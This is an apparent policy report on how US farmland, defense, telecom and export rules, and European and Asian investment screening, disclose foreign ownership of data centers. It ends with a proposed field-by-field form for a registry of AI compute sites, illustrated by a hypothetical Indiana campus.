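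Foreign investors held or leased about 47.2 million acres in 2024, or 3.6 percent of privately held U.S. agricultural land, according to The Farmer's Exchange's *AFBF* (2026). USDA cannot use the Agricultural Foreign Investment Disclosure Act (AFIDA) to block a purchase or impose conditions on it, as Mondaq's *USDA Proposes Major Overhaul Of AFIDA Rules* (2026) explains. AFIDA is therefore a closer precedent for a compute registry than CFIUS review is.

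### How the farmland rule works now

AFIDA treats a company organized in the United States as foreign if one foreign owner, or a group of foreign owners acting together, holds at least 10 percent of it. If the foreign owners act independently, the threshold is 50 percent in total. Tenants have to report only leases of ten years or longer, according to the USDA Farm Service Agency's brochure *Foreign Investors Who Hold Agricultural Land* (2024).

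Suppose the Ohio campus was a soybean field until the year before the project company took its 99-year ground lease. The lease is long enough to report. The project company is nominally American, but it would probably count as foreign and have to file because the sovereign fund indirectly supplied a quarter of its equity.

The filing might still not name the sovereign fund, because the Farm Service Agency's *Instructions for Completing Form FSA-153* require filers to list owners only "to the third tier". Counting up from the project company, the holding company is the first tier, the main fund the second, the feeder fund the third and the sovereign fund the fourth. Filers can draw a dotted line from the third tier to an "ultimate" foreign owner, but USDA acknowledges that incomplete answers often hide the country behind an investment.

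USDA can also miss an owner's country much lower in the chain. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, illustrated the problem in 2024 with a hypothetical holding that has a 51 percent investor from the Cayman Islands and a 49 percent Russian owner on the second tier. USDA's data would show the holding as Cayman-owned only, according to Arnold & Porter's *USDA Proposes Major Overhaul Of AFIDA Rules* (2026). DTN (2024), a farm news service, says more cautiously that the Russian share "might not be reported".

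The gap matters because USDA uses the investor's country to decide which filings to pass on. Officials told GAO (2024) that since February 2024, USDA has sent filings from Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian investors to the Defense Department and the FBI. A holding listed under the Cayman Islands could miss that check. At the time, USDA staff were scanning paper forms and emailing them.

### What USDA proposed in June 2026

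USDA proposed much broader rules in the Federal Register (2026) on June 25 and has moved the program from its Farm Service Agency to its Office of Homeland Security.

| Subject | Present rule | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ownership that makes a US company "foreign" | 10% for one owner or a group acting together; 50% for unrelated owners combined | 10% for all foreign owners combined, whether or not they act together |
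| Owners from adversary countries | Same thresholds | Any stake |
| Foreign owners with decision-making power | No separate test | Any stake |
| Leases | Ten years or longer | One year or longer in total; any length for tenants linked to an adversary |
| Easements and rights of way for non-farm uses | Exempt | Reportable |
| Mortgages and other security interests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Layers of ownership | Three | All |

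The combined 10 percent threshold would make the biggest difference to data centers. Foreigners together probably own more than a tenth of most large American technology companies through pension funds, index funds and private accounts. Under the proposal, a listed cloud company could count as foreign and have to report each new campus on former farmland. USDA also asked whether it should lower the threshold to 5 percent.

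The proposed rule on adversaries is stricter still. USDA would define a foreign adversary to include the governments, companies and citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Read literally, the proposal could make an American company count as foreign because a Russian citizen in Moscow owned one share. Few listed companies could rule that out, since they don't know everyone who holds their shares through a broker.

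USDA's test for a "beneficial owner" depends on control, with no minimum ownership percentage. It would cover any foreign person who "exercises decision-making authority" over the land or the company that holds it, through a contract or any other arrangement. That authority includes the power to direct the property's sale, lease or use. USDA's example is a board of directors that runs a foreign nonprofit with American farmland.

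In Ohio, the sovereign fund with a direct 5 percent stake and a veto over the choice of operator might meet this test, though its lawyers could argue that a veto lets it block a decision but not direct one. A foreign company that ran the site under a contract could arguably qualify too, because it decides how to use the property. Unlike the Corporate Transparency Act, the proposal allows a foreign government to be a beneficial owner. It excludes Americans, however much power they have over the site.

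If reporting rules covered shorter leases and easements, more of the companies around a data center campus would have to report. A foreign-owned utility might have to report the right of way for a power line, and a foreign tenant might have to report a three-year lease. The lease rule would not cover a customer who only rents computing time, because that customer has no interest in the land.

The five-year limit would still exclude many sites from AFIDA. If farming on the Ohio land stopped in 2025 and the sovereign fund bought its direct stake in 2031, the land would no longer count as agricultural under the basic test. Solar panels might change that, because USDA would add solar power to the activities that make land agricultural. Two otherwise identical campuses could have different reporting duties because only one has panels in the next field.

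### The draft form of October 2026

On October 29, USDA published a draft of its 15-item online form. Filers would draw a full ownership diagram that extends beyond the third tier. They would also provide the owners' tax or foreign passport numbers, telephone numbers and email addresses. They would have to identify an "ultimate owner", a term that does not appear in the June proposal but that USDA says the final rule will define.

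Arnold & Porter reads "ultimate owner" as an attempt to find out which country is behind an investment, while the beneficial-owner test identifies who controls the land. For example, if a foreign pension fund supplies nearly all the money and an American manager makes every decision, the ultimate owner may be foreign although no foreigner controls the site. The firm suggests that companies ask USDA to publish the definition for comment before finalizing it, since courts can reject a final rule that goes too far beyond what an agency proposed. The request is fair because filers cannot judge the cost of tracing an ultimate owner until they know how far up the ownership chain they must go.

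The draft adds fields for the lender and the loan number. Kelley Drye's *USDA Announces Online Reporting For AFIDA* (2026) says these would apply to purchases on credit or in installments. Lenders would not have to file, because mortgages stay exempt. The fields would therefore reveal a foreign bank that financed the original purchase, but probably not the foreign fund that later bought 54 percent of the Ohio building loan.

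Another new option would let a filer report that it acquired land through a merger or the purchase of a company. This could reveal sales of project companies, which county records do not show. The proposal also gives a company 90 days to report after a change in its owners makes it foreign. Leaseholders would have to give an expiry date, so USDA would know when control of the land might change next.

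Filers would also draw the boundaries of their land on a digital map and mark how they use each part. They can currently describe a parcel by its landmarks, which does little to help officials judge how close it is to a military base. A map would also help a registry connect the landowner with the buildings, though the draft has no field for the owner of a building or of the machines inside it.

### The cost, the objections and the timetable

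USDA expects 5,438 responses a year, averaging 0.94 hours each and totaling 5,109.5 hours. It allows 30 minutes for the form and 30 minutes for the map on a new filing, and 15 minutes for an update. Kelley Drye responds that energy companies often file dozens or hundreds of reports at a time and would need several hours for each. The firm thinks USDA's total hours for the whole country might cover one mid-sized energy company.

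Kelley Drye represents companies that would have to file, but USDA's figure does look too low for an owner with a complicated structure. FinCEN estimated that such an owner would need about 11 hours for a form with no diagram or map. The extra hours would matter far more to a family that inherited a small farm than to the owner of an AI campus.

Energy companies have been among the loudest critics of the proposed USDA rule. *Proposed USDA rule overhaul spills over to energy projects* (Tamborrino, 2026) reported concern in the renewable and fossil fuel industries and among some Senate Democrats. Companies with a few foreign minority investors also object that USDA would treat them much like companies that an adversary owns. Their complaint has some merit on security as well as cost, because if thousands of ordinary listed companies had to file, officials would find it harder to spot the few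 filings that deserve attention, unless they could sort them by country and type of control.

Penalties would rise much faster under the proposal. A late filer now owes 0.1 percent of the value of its interest in the land for each week, up to 25 percent, a maximum it takes almost five years to reach. Most late filers would instead owe an initial $250 plus 1.5 percent a week, reaching the maximum in about 17 weeks. Adversaries would owe 2.5 percent a week and reach it in ten. On a $40 million interest, most late filers would owe about $600,000 a week instead of $40,000. USDA would also no longer be able to reduce penalties for extenuating circumstances.

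It is unclear how USDA would value an interest in leased land. In one of its examples, a developer leases land assessed for tax at $1 million for 50 years, but pays only $1 a year for the first ten while it studies a project. The draft form would use the latest tax assessment as a benchmark. Tenants may have trouble getting that figure from the landowner, and it may be out of date if the site was last assessed when it was a field.

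USDA had not published a final rule by December 2, 2026. It closed the first comment period on August 10 and reopened it on November 27, with a new deadline of December 11. Comments on the draft form are due by December 28. Congress may also change the law. The House passed a farm bill in April, and a Senate draft released in June would strengthen AFIDA, according to National Law Review's *USDA Proposes Changes to AFIDA Rules and Enforcement* (2026).

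### What defense contractors declare

Companies that want access to classified information have to answer broader questions about foreign influence. They complete Standard Form 328, the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests, as part of their application for a facility clearance. A cloud company that hosts classified work would need this clearance, for example. The company must explain each "yes" answer, and the government decides whether to require protections such as a board on which the foreign owner has no vote.

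A contractor must disclose any foreign holding, direct or indirect, of 5 percent or more of any class of its stock. Companies without stock, such as partnerships, answer a similar question about capital commitments. The form also covers foreign directors and executives, and any foreign person's power to appoint or remove them. The contractor must also declare any position an American director holds with a foreign company.

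Much of the form is about influence without ownership. Contractors must declare any debts to foreign persons and any contracts with them. They must also say whether they earned 5 percent or more of their revenue or income from one foreign person, or 30 percent or more from foreign persons combined. These questions would reveal a foreign AI developer that paid most of the rent at a site, even if it owned nothing there. Under the debt question, the Ohio project company would have to declare the foreign fund that bought 54 percent of its loan, if it knew about the purchase.

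A contractor must declare whether 10 percent or more of any class of its voting stock is held in nominee shares, in "street names" (the names of brokers that hold shares for their customers), or in any other form that does not identify the beneficial owner. Street names are routine for listed companies, so a "yes" is not suspicious by itself. But it shows officials that the list of owners is incomplete, whereas a blank space on an AFIDA diagram could mean either that the missing shares have no owner or that nobody checked.

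The form's main limitation is who has to complete it. In Ohio, the cloud company might file because of its classified contract, while the building's owner did not. The company's certificate would describe only the company, though the government could still ask about the landlord when it reviewed the lease and the security of the rooms. No one would file a certificate for a campus that did only commercial AI work.

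The contract question is also very broad. A data center operator may buy transformers from a Korean company, cooling equipment from a German one and insurance in London. None of these foreign contracts normally gives the supplier any say over the site.

### What telecom licensees declare

In January 2026, the FCC adopted a declaration about foreign adversaries that is separate from its percentage tests for foreign ownership. Holders of many kinds of license and authorization must state whether a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct them. Those that answer yes must give details of the interests involved.

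This approach saves most companies effort because they can answer no and stop. It also leaves officials less to check, since those companies do not have to submit their whole ownership charts. The headline of PolicyRisk's *FCC Seeks Foreign Control Data From 18,000 Firms* (2026) gives an idea of the scale.

The disclosure duty applies to license holders, so it does not cover data centers as a group. An operator that buys its internet connection from a telecom company does not need its own telecom license. One that also lands an undersea cable needs a license from the FCC, and some operators hold radio licenses for their own communications. Their declarations would describe the licensee, but would not list its computing clusters or name a separate company that owned the building or the chips.

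The declaration would also miss most of the sovereign investors in AI campuses. Abu Dhabi, Kuwait and Singapore are not foreign adversaries under US rules. If Abu Dhabi's MGX controlled an FCC licensee, and no adversary such as China had any power over the licensee, it could truthfully answer no. Officials would not learn from the declaration that Abu Dhabi controlled the company.

### What chip sellers must find out about buyers

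Export controls make chip sellers responsible for finding out who owns their customers. Since late 2023, exporters have generally needed a license to send the most advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies even if the chips go to a third country, as when the buyer is a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore.

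This test works well when one company clearly controls the buyer, but less well for a joint venture. If a Chinese company and a Malaysian company each own half of a data center business and must agree on every decision, the business may have no single ultimate parent. A seller that asked only where the parent is headquartered might get no useful answer, and would have to ask who the two owners are and what each can decide.

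A sale within the United States is not normally an export. If a foreign-owned Delaware company bought chips for the Ohio campus from an American supplier, the buyer's foreign parent would not ordinarily trigger a need for an export license. Export rules could still apply if the supplier knew that the buyer planned to send the chips abroad. Export records therefore reveal more about who owns clusters in Malaysia than about who owns them in Ohio.

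BIS has also used a much longer questionnaire for data centers abroad. In October 2024, it opened its Validated End-User program to them, so that an approved data center could receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their ownership, subsidiaries, joint ventures, and relationships with governments and armed forces. They also had to describe their security and identify their customers. US officials could visit the site.

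The Biden administration reorganized the program in January 2025 as part of a wider rule on chip exports, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. The questionnaire is therefore more useful as a model than as a source of current data. Unlike the other forms, it would let an official compare a data center's owners with its customers. If a state fund owned a data center and the same state's army rented the machines, both facts would be in one application.

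The BIS Affiliates Rule, the 50 percent test for foreign companies with blacklisted owners, is suspended through January 10, 2027. BIS issued the rule in September 2025, suspended it that November for a year and then extended the suspension. Unless BIS acts, the rule will take effect again on January 11, 2027.

When the rule applies, a seller that knows a blacklisted company owns part of a customer must find out how much. If the seller cannot, it must resolve the doubt another way or obtain a license before shipping. The customer has a reason to answer because it does not get the chips otherwise. A registry has no shipment to withhold, so it would need another way to deal with an owner who refuses to answer.

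### Which questions a registry could reuse

USDA's request for a full ownership diagram would be the most valuable of these questions for a registry, especially if companies also had to give the percentages by person and country that the June proposal requires. The diagram could show the fourth-tier sovereign fund in the Ohio case, which FinCEN's old form and the present AFIDA form do not reliably show. A registry should record each country's share rather than assign a site a single nationality. Otherwise even a complete declaration could produce a misleading record, as in GAO's example of the Russian owner.

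SF 328's questions on foreign debt and nominee shares would also work for data centers with little change. The contract question would need to be narrowed to agreements that let a foreign person run the site, enter it, choose its tenants or switch off its machines. That would leave out the German cooling supplier unless its engineers could shut down the system from abroad.

The FCC's declaration could be a quick opening question to help officials decide which entries to read first. It could not replace the ownership diagram, because a company controlled by Abu Dhabi would pass it. The ultimate-parent question from export controls would suit a hyperscaler's subsidiary, but a joint venture would need the option to answer "none" and list its partners. A customer list like the one in the Validated End-User questionnaire would add the missing information about who uses the machines, though companies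 would consider it far more sensitive than their ownership.

The existing rules on who must file would not work for a registry of AI data centers. A company can build a large cluster on old industrial land, do no classified work, hold no telecom license and buy its chips from an American supplier. Its owners would then avoid all four sets of questions. A registry would have to base the filing requirement on the size of the cluster and apply it to American and foreign owners alike.

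A registry that collected the underlying ownership percentages would not have to match its thresholds to any other agency's. A company with one foreign shareholder at 7 percent must answer yes to the share question on SF 328, but that shareholder alone does not make the company foreign under AFIDA's present rule. Agencies also define adversaries differently. USDA's proposal names four countries and lets the Secretary of State add others, while the Commerce Department's list also includes Cuba. USDA rejected that list partly because it refers to regimes that no longer exist. If the registry recorded "7 percent, Cuba" instead of "no adversary ownership", each agency could apply its own rule, and the entry would still be useful after the lists changed.

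## Ownership and investment rules for data centers in Europe and Asia

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a compulsory database of data centers with a field for the owner's name. In June 2026 it also passed a law on reviewing foreign investments, including those made in a European company through a subsidiary in another EU country. Neither the database nor the law is aimed at tracking AI clusters. Several governments in Europe and Asia also have their own rules.

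### The EU data center database

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) set out what operators must file in the database, as a step toward rating data centers on their energy and water use. Operators must report every year on each data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. About 700 H100 chips would reach that level, while meeting the threshold in Biden's executive order would take roughly 100,000. Any cluster that a US registry would be likely to cover is therefore far above the European threshold, as are many sites with no AI chips.

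The first reports were due on September 15, 2024, and later ones are due every May 15 for the previous calendar year. Each data center on a campus needs its own report. The operator gives the site's name, type, municipality and opening date, and the name and contact details of its owner and operator. Most other entries concern electricity, water, waste heat and cooling. Operators also report server performance, but they may take it from a table of ordinary processors. The figure is therefore probably a poor guide to a site's AI chips, and a registry would learn more from the power demand of the installed equipment.

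The public can see only totals and averages from the EU database, for each country and for the EU as a whole. The largest size category starts at 10 megawatts, which puts an 11-megawatt site in the same group as a gigawatt campus. The Commission and the national government can read the individual entries but must keep them confidential, including the owner's name. Texas, by contrast, names owners on its public list of tax-exempt data centers. The EU directive behind the database requires owners and operators to publish some information themselves, apart from trade secrets, so some names may be public elsewhere. Draft rules from the European Commission (2026) would create a label showing a site's name, type, location and operator, but apparently not its owner.

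The published figures include the number of data centers that reported but not the number that should have, so readers cannot tell from them how complete the database is. The rules also let operators omit certain measurements for technical reasons in the first year, and let operators that rent out space submit server figures for only part of their floor area in the first two years. A Danish order on Retsinformation, the country's official legal database, exempts data centers that serve only defense and civil protection.

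The database comes closer to a compute registry than any federal scheme in the United States, because reporting is compulsory, regular and specific to each site. Its main weakness is the owner field, because the European Commission defines three kinds of operator and two kinds of customer but never defines "owner". An operator of a site like the Ohio campus could plausibly name the family trust that owns the land or the project company that owns the building. The operator would not have to give anyone's shareholding, nationality or veto rights, or name the project company's parent.

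In a colocation data center, customers install and manage their own servers in rented space. The operator may gather customers' figures through an "anonymous internal reporting mechanism", so it could report the servers' power demand without naming the company that owns the chips in them.

An owner that does not run the site may also be unable to correct its entry. The European Commission's *FAQ on European database on data centres* (2024) describes user roles for Commission officials, national authorities and operators. Annual reporting also delays updates. If operators name the owner for the calendar year they are reporting on, a sale in January might not show up until May of the following year, 16 months later.

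### The EU's new screening law

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) sets minimum rules for how member states review foreign investments, and applies from January 17, 2028. All 27 countries already have such reviews, according to Barth, Kemp and Coleman of the law firm Linklaters. They think the main change is that every member state will require buyers in a list of sensitive sectors to get approval before closing a deal. National governments will still make the decisions, and the Commission can give opinions.

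The list covers AI developers more clearly than data centers. Approval is compulsory if the target company researches or develops general-purpose AI models that either have "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable models, or are suited to space or defense. The list also covers companies that build systems on such models. It would not cover a company on that ground if the company only houses or powers the computers.

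Digital infrastructure is on the list only if the national government has judged the specific company critical. The European Parliament and Council name cloud providers and public communications networks as examples of companies to assess. They don't name landlords that provide no cloud service, but a government could still judge one critical. Two countries could therefore treat the same kind of AI campus differently.

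The new EU regulation covers foreign investors' subsidiaries in the EU, whereas the US Corporate Transparency Act now exempts a foreign sovereign fund's Delaware company. A Luxembourg company controlled directly or indirectly by such a fund would count as a foreign investor's subsidiary and could need approval to buy a French data center company. The present EU regulation covers only direct investments from outside the EU, although many member states already review purchases by foreign-controlled subsidiaries under their own laws.

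An investment is covered only if the investor gains "effective participation in the management or control" of the target, and no fixed percentage determines this. The investor can gain it through shares, votes, board seats or contracts, including leverage as a supplier. A purely financial holding does not count. The sovereign fund with a 5 percent stake in Ohio and a veto over the operator might well be covered. A Gulf state that supplied money to an independently managed European fund probably would not be, unless it controlled the fund.

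If a non-EU government controls the buyer of a company on the list, the country reviewing the deal must notify the other member states and the Commission within 15 days of the filing. State funding, special rights and state-appointed directors can be signs of such control. The notification must include the buyer's beneficial owner, ownership structure and source of money, and the target's ownership before and after the deal. Officials can request this information from anyone in either company's chain of control, normally with a 15-day deadline.

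A beneficial owner is usually an individual here too, but if officials cannot identify one, they name the highest entity they can find. This works better for a sovereign fund than the EU's anti-money-laundering rules do, since those might require naming its chair. Officials must also consider whether the investor has an "opaque ownership structure", for example because it uses many layers or nominee shareholders. Layers are common in data center finance for ordinary reasons, so this factor would be most useful if officials asked for an explanation before treating a structure as suspicious.

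The Commission can also give an opinion on several investments together, such as those made by one investor or involving the same infrastructure. It could use this power to raise concerns about a fund that bought small stakes in data centers across five countries, but it would first have to learn about each purchase.

New construction is the largest gap, as it is in the United States. The requirement for advance approval does not apply to greenfield investments, although member states may choose to review them. The venture that MGX, Bpifrance and Mistral plan in France would probably count as greenfield if it builds new campuses, so any review would depend on French law. *算力即控制权* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai, quotes a Freshfields adviser who warned that building from scratch is no longer necessarily a safe route into Europe because of the attention AI now attracts.

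### The national triggers

In the Netherlands, a buyer must notify the government before taking control of data center services with a power capacity above 50 megawatts, under the decree *Besluit ongewenste zeggenschap telecommunicatie* (Staatsblad, 2020). The total includes data centers that the buyer's group already controls, so three 20-megawatt sites together exceed the threshold. The buyer must notify the government regardless of capacity if the company serves the security agencies, the defense ministry or the national police.

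A company below the threshold can still be covered if it offers several kinds of internet service. The decree adds up how close it comes to each threshold:

score = internet or phone users ÷ 100,000 + networks connected to an internet exchange ÷ 300 + data center megawatts ÷ 50 + .nl domain names hosted ÷ 400,000

A score of 1 or more triggers the duty. A company that has 30 megawatts of data centers and hosts 200,000 Dutch domain names scores 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1, even though neither business alone would reach the threshold.

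Sources differ on whether holding exactly 30 percent of the votes counts by itself as control. Freshfields' *Digital infrastructure* (2026), a law firm's survey of the rules, gives the threshold as 30 percent or more. A notice in the Staatscourant (2019), another official gazette, described the bill as requiring more than 30 percent, held directly or indirectly, or the power to appoint over half the board.

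It is less clear whether the Dutch rule covers a large AI campus with one tenant. The bill, published on the government site Officiële bekendmakingen, excluded data centers solely or mainly for the owner's own use. The decree's accompanying note gives a bank's or search company's own data center as examples of this exclusion, but adds that the rule covers only multi-tenant sites. The Abilene buildings, which their owners lease to Oracle, are neither for the owners' own use nor multi-tenant. A buyer of a similar Dutch campus could argue that it had nothing to report.

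Freshfields reports that Germany sets a much lower threshold and that the United Kingdom's narrower rule currently covers data centers only if they directly or indirectly serve certain public authorities. British ministers plan to extend the rule to every data center that a third party operates.

Japan's parliament amended its foreign exchange law in May 2026 to tighten reviews of indirect acquisitions, 高 reports. In an indirect acquisition, the buyer purchases a company higher in the ownership chain. The possible sale of Stack's data centers in Japan and elsewhere could be one. Japan also plans a review body similar to CFIUS.

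| Country | What triggers a filing or review | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Control of multi-tenant data centers above 50 MW in total, or of any that serve the security agencies, defense ministry or police | In force since October 2020 | Official decree in Staatsblad; 30% of votes from Freshfields |
| Germany | Investment in a data center of 3.5 MW or more | In force for several years | Freshfields |
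| United Kingdom, present rule | Services to certain public authorities | In force | Freshfields |
| United Kingdom, planned rule | Any data center that a third party operates | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027, as of June 2026 | Freshfields |
| Japan | Indirect acquisitions, with no data center threshold reported | Passed in May 2026 | 高 |

China's security review does not expressly mention data centers, but Freshfields considers it broad enough to cover them. The firm knew of no public case of China intervening in a foreign data center investment.

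### Megawatts or function

A threshold in megawatts lets a buyer work out in advance whether it must file. The Dutch government considered floor space, racks, servers and electricity consumption before choosing power capacity as the measure most likely to last. It wanted to cover companies with about 6 percent of the market, which was roughly 50 of the 838 megawatts that Dutch multi-tenant sites had at the time. The government admitted that no single figure was objectively right. If the market doubled, 50 megawatts would be 3 percent of it, so a fixed threshold needs regular review.

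Rules based on function can cover a small site with important customers. In May 2026, the Dutch government blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a cloud provider that hosts the country's digital identity platform. Such a provider may be very important to the state even if it uses little power. But a landlord may not know every public body its tenants serve, especially if the rule also counts indirect services, as the British one does.

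Function is a poor test for deciding which AI training sites to cover. Most of these rules are meant to protect services people rely on, such as internet access or emergency communications. A campus that trains models for one developer could shut down for a month without interrupting any such service, yet still be one of the most important AI sites in the country. A compute registry would therefore do better to use size, preferably measured in computing power as well as megawatts.

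The Dutch rule has no exemption for domestic or EU buyers, according to Freshfields. A Dutch pension fund must notify the government just as a foreign state must, so nobody has to determine whether a buyer is foreign before filing. The EU regulation does not cover European investors unless someone outside the EU controls them. This saves those investors paperwork, but officials therefore cannot use the regulation's filings to add up all the capacity one European owner holds.

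### After the deal closes

EU governments will have some power to review deals after they close. For an investment that did not need advance approval, they must be able to open a review until at least 15 months after closing, and may set a limit of up to five years. If a deal needed approval and the buyer did not file on time, the minimum is 24 months. The US government took about four years to identify the Jupiter Systems purchase, so a European country that adopted only the minimum period could find a similar deal too late to act.

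Member states will also share a secure database, due by July 17, 2027, of the investments they have notified to one another. It will record the investor, the target and the outcome, with some cases going back to October 2020. The regulation does not require an approved investor to report later changes in its own ownership, with one exception. Reorganizations within a corporate group are normally exempt, but the regulation applies if the group adds a company from a non-EU country that was not already in the chain above the target.

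The Dutch minister can prohibit an investor from acquiring or keeping control, and so can act even after a deal closes. The minister may still need a new notification, or another source, to learn that an owner has changed. In Germany, operators of critical facilities must register them under a separate law on physical security, which gives officials a lasting list of sites and operators, though Freshfields does not mention any duty to declare shareholders. Japan's amendment could provide information about a sale higher in the ownership chain, but only when a new deal occurs.

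The EU's data center database is updated every year, whether or not there has been a deal. If confidentiality rules allowed it, a national official could compare the database with the investment screening files and ask why a site had a new owner but no filing. The official would still have to check a national company register to find a sale of shares in the holding company. An EU court ruling has limited public access to the ownership details in these registers.

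Investors can also choose structures that attract less attention. The Freshfields adviser quoted by 高 recommends that Chinese companies in Europe take passive minority stakes, let a local team run the site and keep sensitive customers separate. These steps may reduce the risk, but the EU database would then list a local operator and perhaps a local owner, and not the Chinese investor.

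## What a registry form could ask, field by field

An investor behind a local operator would find it harder to stay off the record in Australia. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2018) provides for a confidential government register of critical infrastructure and requires both operators and owners to file. The operator describes the site and how it runs. An owner with a stake of at least 10 percent, or a smaller one that brings influence, describes that stake and names everyone who can influence the owner, everyone who can influence them, and so on to the top of the chain. NGM's *CISC compliance*, a consultancy's guide, lists data storage and processing among the assets that companies must register. The law focuses on services the country relies on, so it might not cover a campus that only trains AI models for a private developer.

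The nearest American proposal, the Data Center Oversight Act, is vaguer. Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced it on October 29, 2026. It would require operators to disclose ownership, energy use and water use to the Energy Information Administration, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for incomplete or misleading reports. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes the bill from Vindman's press release and doesn't define ownership, which could mean the owner of the building, the owner of the chips or the investors behind them. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio plans to combine his proposals on electricity costs, water, land and secrecy agreements into one bill in the Congress that begins in January 2027, according to *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026). That article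 doesn't mention an ownership question, though the bill could include one.

The sample form below takes most of its questions from existing rules or published proposals and adds a few others. Its thresholds are illustrative. No government or legislator is known to have proposed the form as a whole.

### An invented campus

Suppose a campus in Indiana has three buildings, each with 100 megawatts of computing equipment. Together they hold the equivalent of 300,000 H100 chips, which can perform 3 × 10^20 operations per second. A family company owns the land, and an energy company owns the power plant beside the buildings. Each building has its own Delaware project company, and a fund run by an American manager owns all three companies.

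A sovereign fund supplied 30 percent of the investment fund's money, four American pension funds 11 percent each, a Cayman Islands feeder fund 25 percent, and the manager the remaining 1 percent. In a side letter, the manager gave the sovereign fund a veto over the choice of operator.

The operator, a listed American cloud company, leases the chips for five years from a separate chip company. An American investment firm owns 92 percent of the chip company and the sovereign fund owns the other 8 percent. An American bank acts as agent for the $3 billion construction loan, but a foreign credit fund has bought 55 percent of the debt and can replace the operator after a default. Engineers at a German supplier can shut down the cooling system remotely.

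### Which sites would have to register

Megawatts are the easiest measure to check, because the utility knows the figure. Executive Order 14318 offers faster federal permits to AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts, as FOX 7 Austin's *Roy files legislation to track data center water, power use* reports. H.R. 9183, an environmental reporting bill, would apply above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

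A site's electrical power is only a rough guide to its computing power. Epoch AI lists Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 megawatts and the Abilene campus at 824, yet Abilene has about a quarter more computing power (1,019,000 H100 equivalents against 818,000). A site would reach the 10^20 threshold in BIS's 2024 draft at 81 megawatts if it were as efficient as Abilene, and at 127 if it were as efficient as New Carlisle. As chips improve, sites below a fixed threshold for megawatts or number of chips will have more and more computing power.

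Computing power is the better measure if everyone calculates it the same way. The BIS draft in the Federal Register used the theoretical maximum for AI training, counted each multiply-and-add as two operations, and ignored sparsity, a shortcut that raises advertised speeds by skipping zeros. A registry would also have to specify the number format, which the draft did not, because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

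A campus split among companies can avoid any of these triggers if each company counts only its own machines. Each Indiana building has exactly 100 megawatts and 10^20 operations per second, and reporting under both the executive order and the BIS draft starts just above those figures. Under the draft, fast links would have made the three buildings one cluster, even if the first and third were connected only through the second. But the draft had no rule for adding up machines owned by different companies. If a separate company had owned the chips in each building, each could have argued that it had nothing to report.

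Other drafters have tried to close this gap. H.R. 9183 covers a "connected group" of facilities. Landsman's electricity bill, *H.R. 8033* (2026), would count a "group of facilities behind a single point of interconnection", according to a summary on Congress Docket, a website about pending bills. A developer could get around H.R. 8033's wording by giving each building its own grid connection, or by powering one of them from a power plant next door.

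The specimen form would apply to a whole campus, even if its parts had different owners. Buildings on adjoining land would count together if they shared a power supply, a fast network, an operator or a main tenant. Adjoining land alone would not be enough, because unrelated data centers in Northern Virginia might then count as one site. Every owner on the campus would have to file once the campus reached 50 megawatts or 10^20 operations per second, whichever came first.

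A second test would cover scattered holdings. Anyone who owned or leased computing capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second across the country would register each of their sites above 10^19. The investor with three clusters of 4 × 10^19 would have to file under this test, even if each had a different operator. An ordinary data center above 50 megawatts could declare that it had no AI chips and leave most of the form blank.

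### The specimen form

Australia's form is a useful starting point because it has been in use and the Department of Home Affairs' *Critical Infrastructure Asset Registration Form Guidance* (2025) gives instructions for each field. Shavit's "chip-owner" directory is an early published proposal that covers the chips. *OHGOOD*, a later proposal for a body that would track AI chips, explains that the directory would help confirm that a developer had reported all its training.

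| Field | What filers would enter | Existing rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Filer | Name, country, company number, role at the site and a contact | Australia's separate forms for operators and owners |
| 2. Site | Land parcel, map outline, megawatts, chip models and numbers, operations per second | USDA's draft farmland form; BIS's 2024 draft |
| 3. Titles | Separate owners of the land, each building, the power plant and the chips | Texas's list of tax-exempt data centers; Shavit's directory |
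| 4. Chain | Share of votes and of profits at every link, up to a person, a state or a widely held company | CFIUS notices; USDA's draft diagram; Australia's form |
| 5. Control | Vetoes, board seats and powers to appoint or dismiss, with the clause that grants each | CFIUS's control test; Australia's form |
| 6. State links | State shareholdings, directors chosen by a state, and government posts of senior people | CFIUS notices; the defense contractors' form, SF 328 |
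| 7. Lenders | Holders of 10% or more of the debt, who can instruct the agent, and step-in rights | SF 328 and USDA's draft for foreign debt; step-in rights are an addition |
| 8. Leases | End dates, options to renew or buy, consent to move chips, and who picks the next tenant | USDA's farmland form for end dates; the rest is an addition |
| 9. Access | Companies that can enter the halls, administer the machines or cut power and cooling, and from which countries | Australia's question on board members' access; CFIUS mitigation terms |
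| 10. Changes | Any event on a fixed list, usually within 30 days | Australia's form; the Corporate Transparency Act |

**Filer.** The operator would open the entry and receive a site number, and each owner would then file its own part under that number. Indiana would have five filers: the family company, the energy company, the fund manager for all three project companies, the chip company and the operator. This takes more work than a single filing, but the operator does not know who invested in the feeder fund, and the manager may not want to show the operator the side letters. An owner that nobody listed could still avoid filing. On Australia's form, the Department of Home Affairs makes the question about the operator's own parent companies optional, so an operator with no stake in the site may answer "N/A". This form would require every filer, including the operator, to complete field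 4.

**Site.** The form could ask for a parcel number, so that an official can find the deed, and a map, so that they can measure the distance to the nearest military base. The operator already has both, so the field would take little time to fill in. It would not show where chips went if they left the site. Serial numbers would help investigators recognize the chips elsewhere, and the chip company probably has a list of those numbers for its own lenders.

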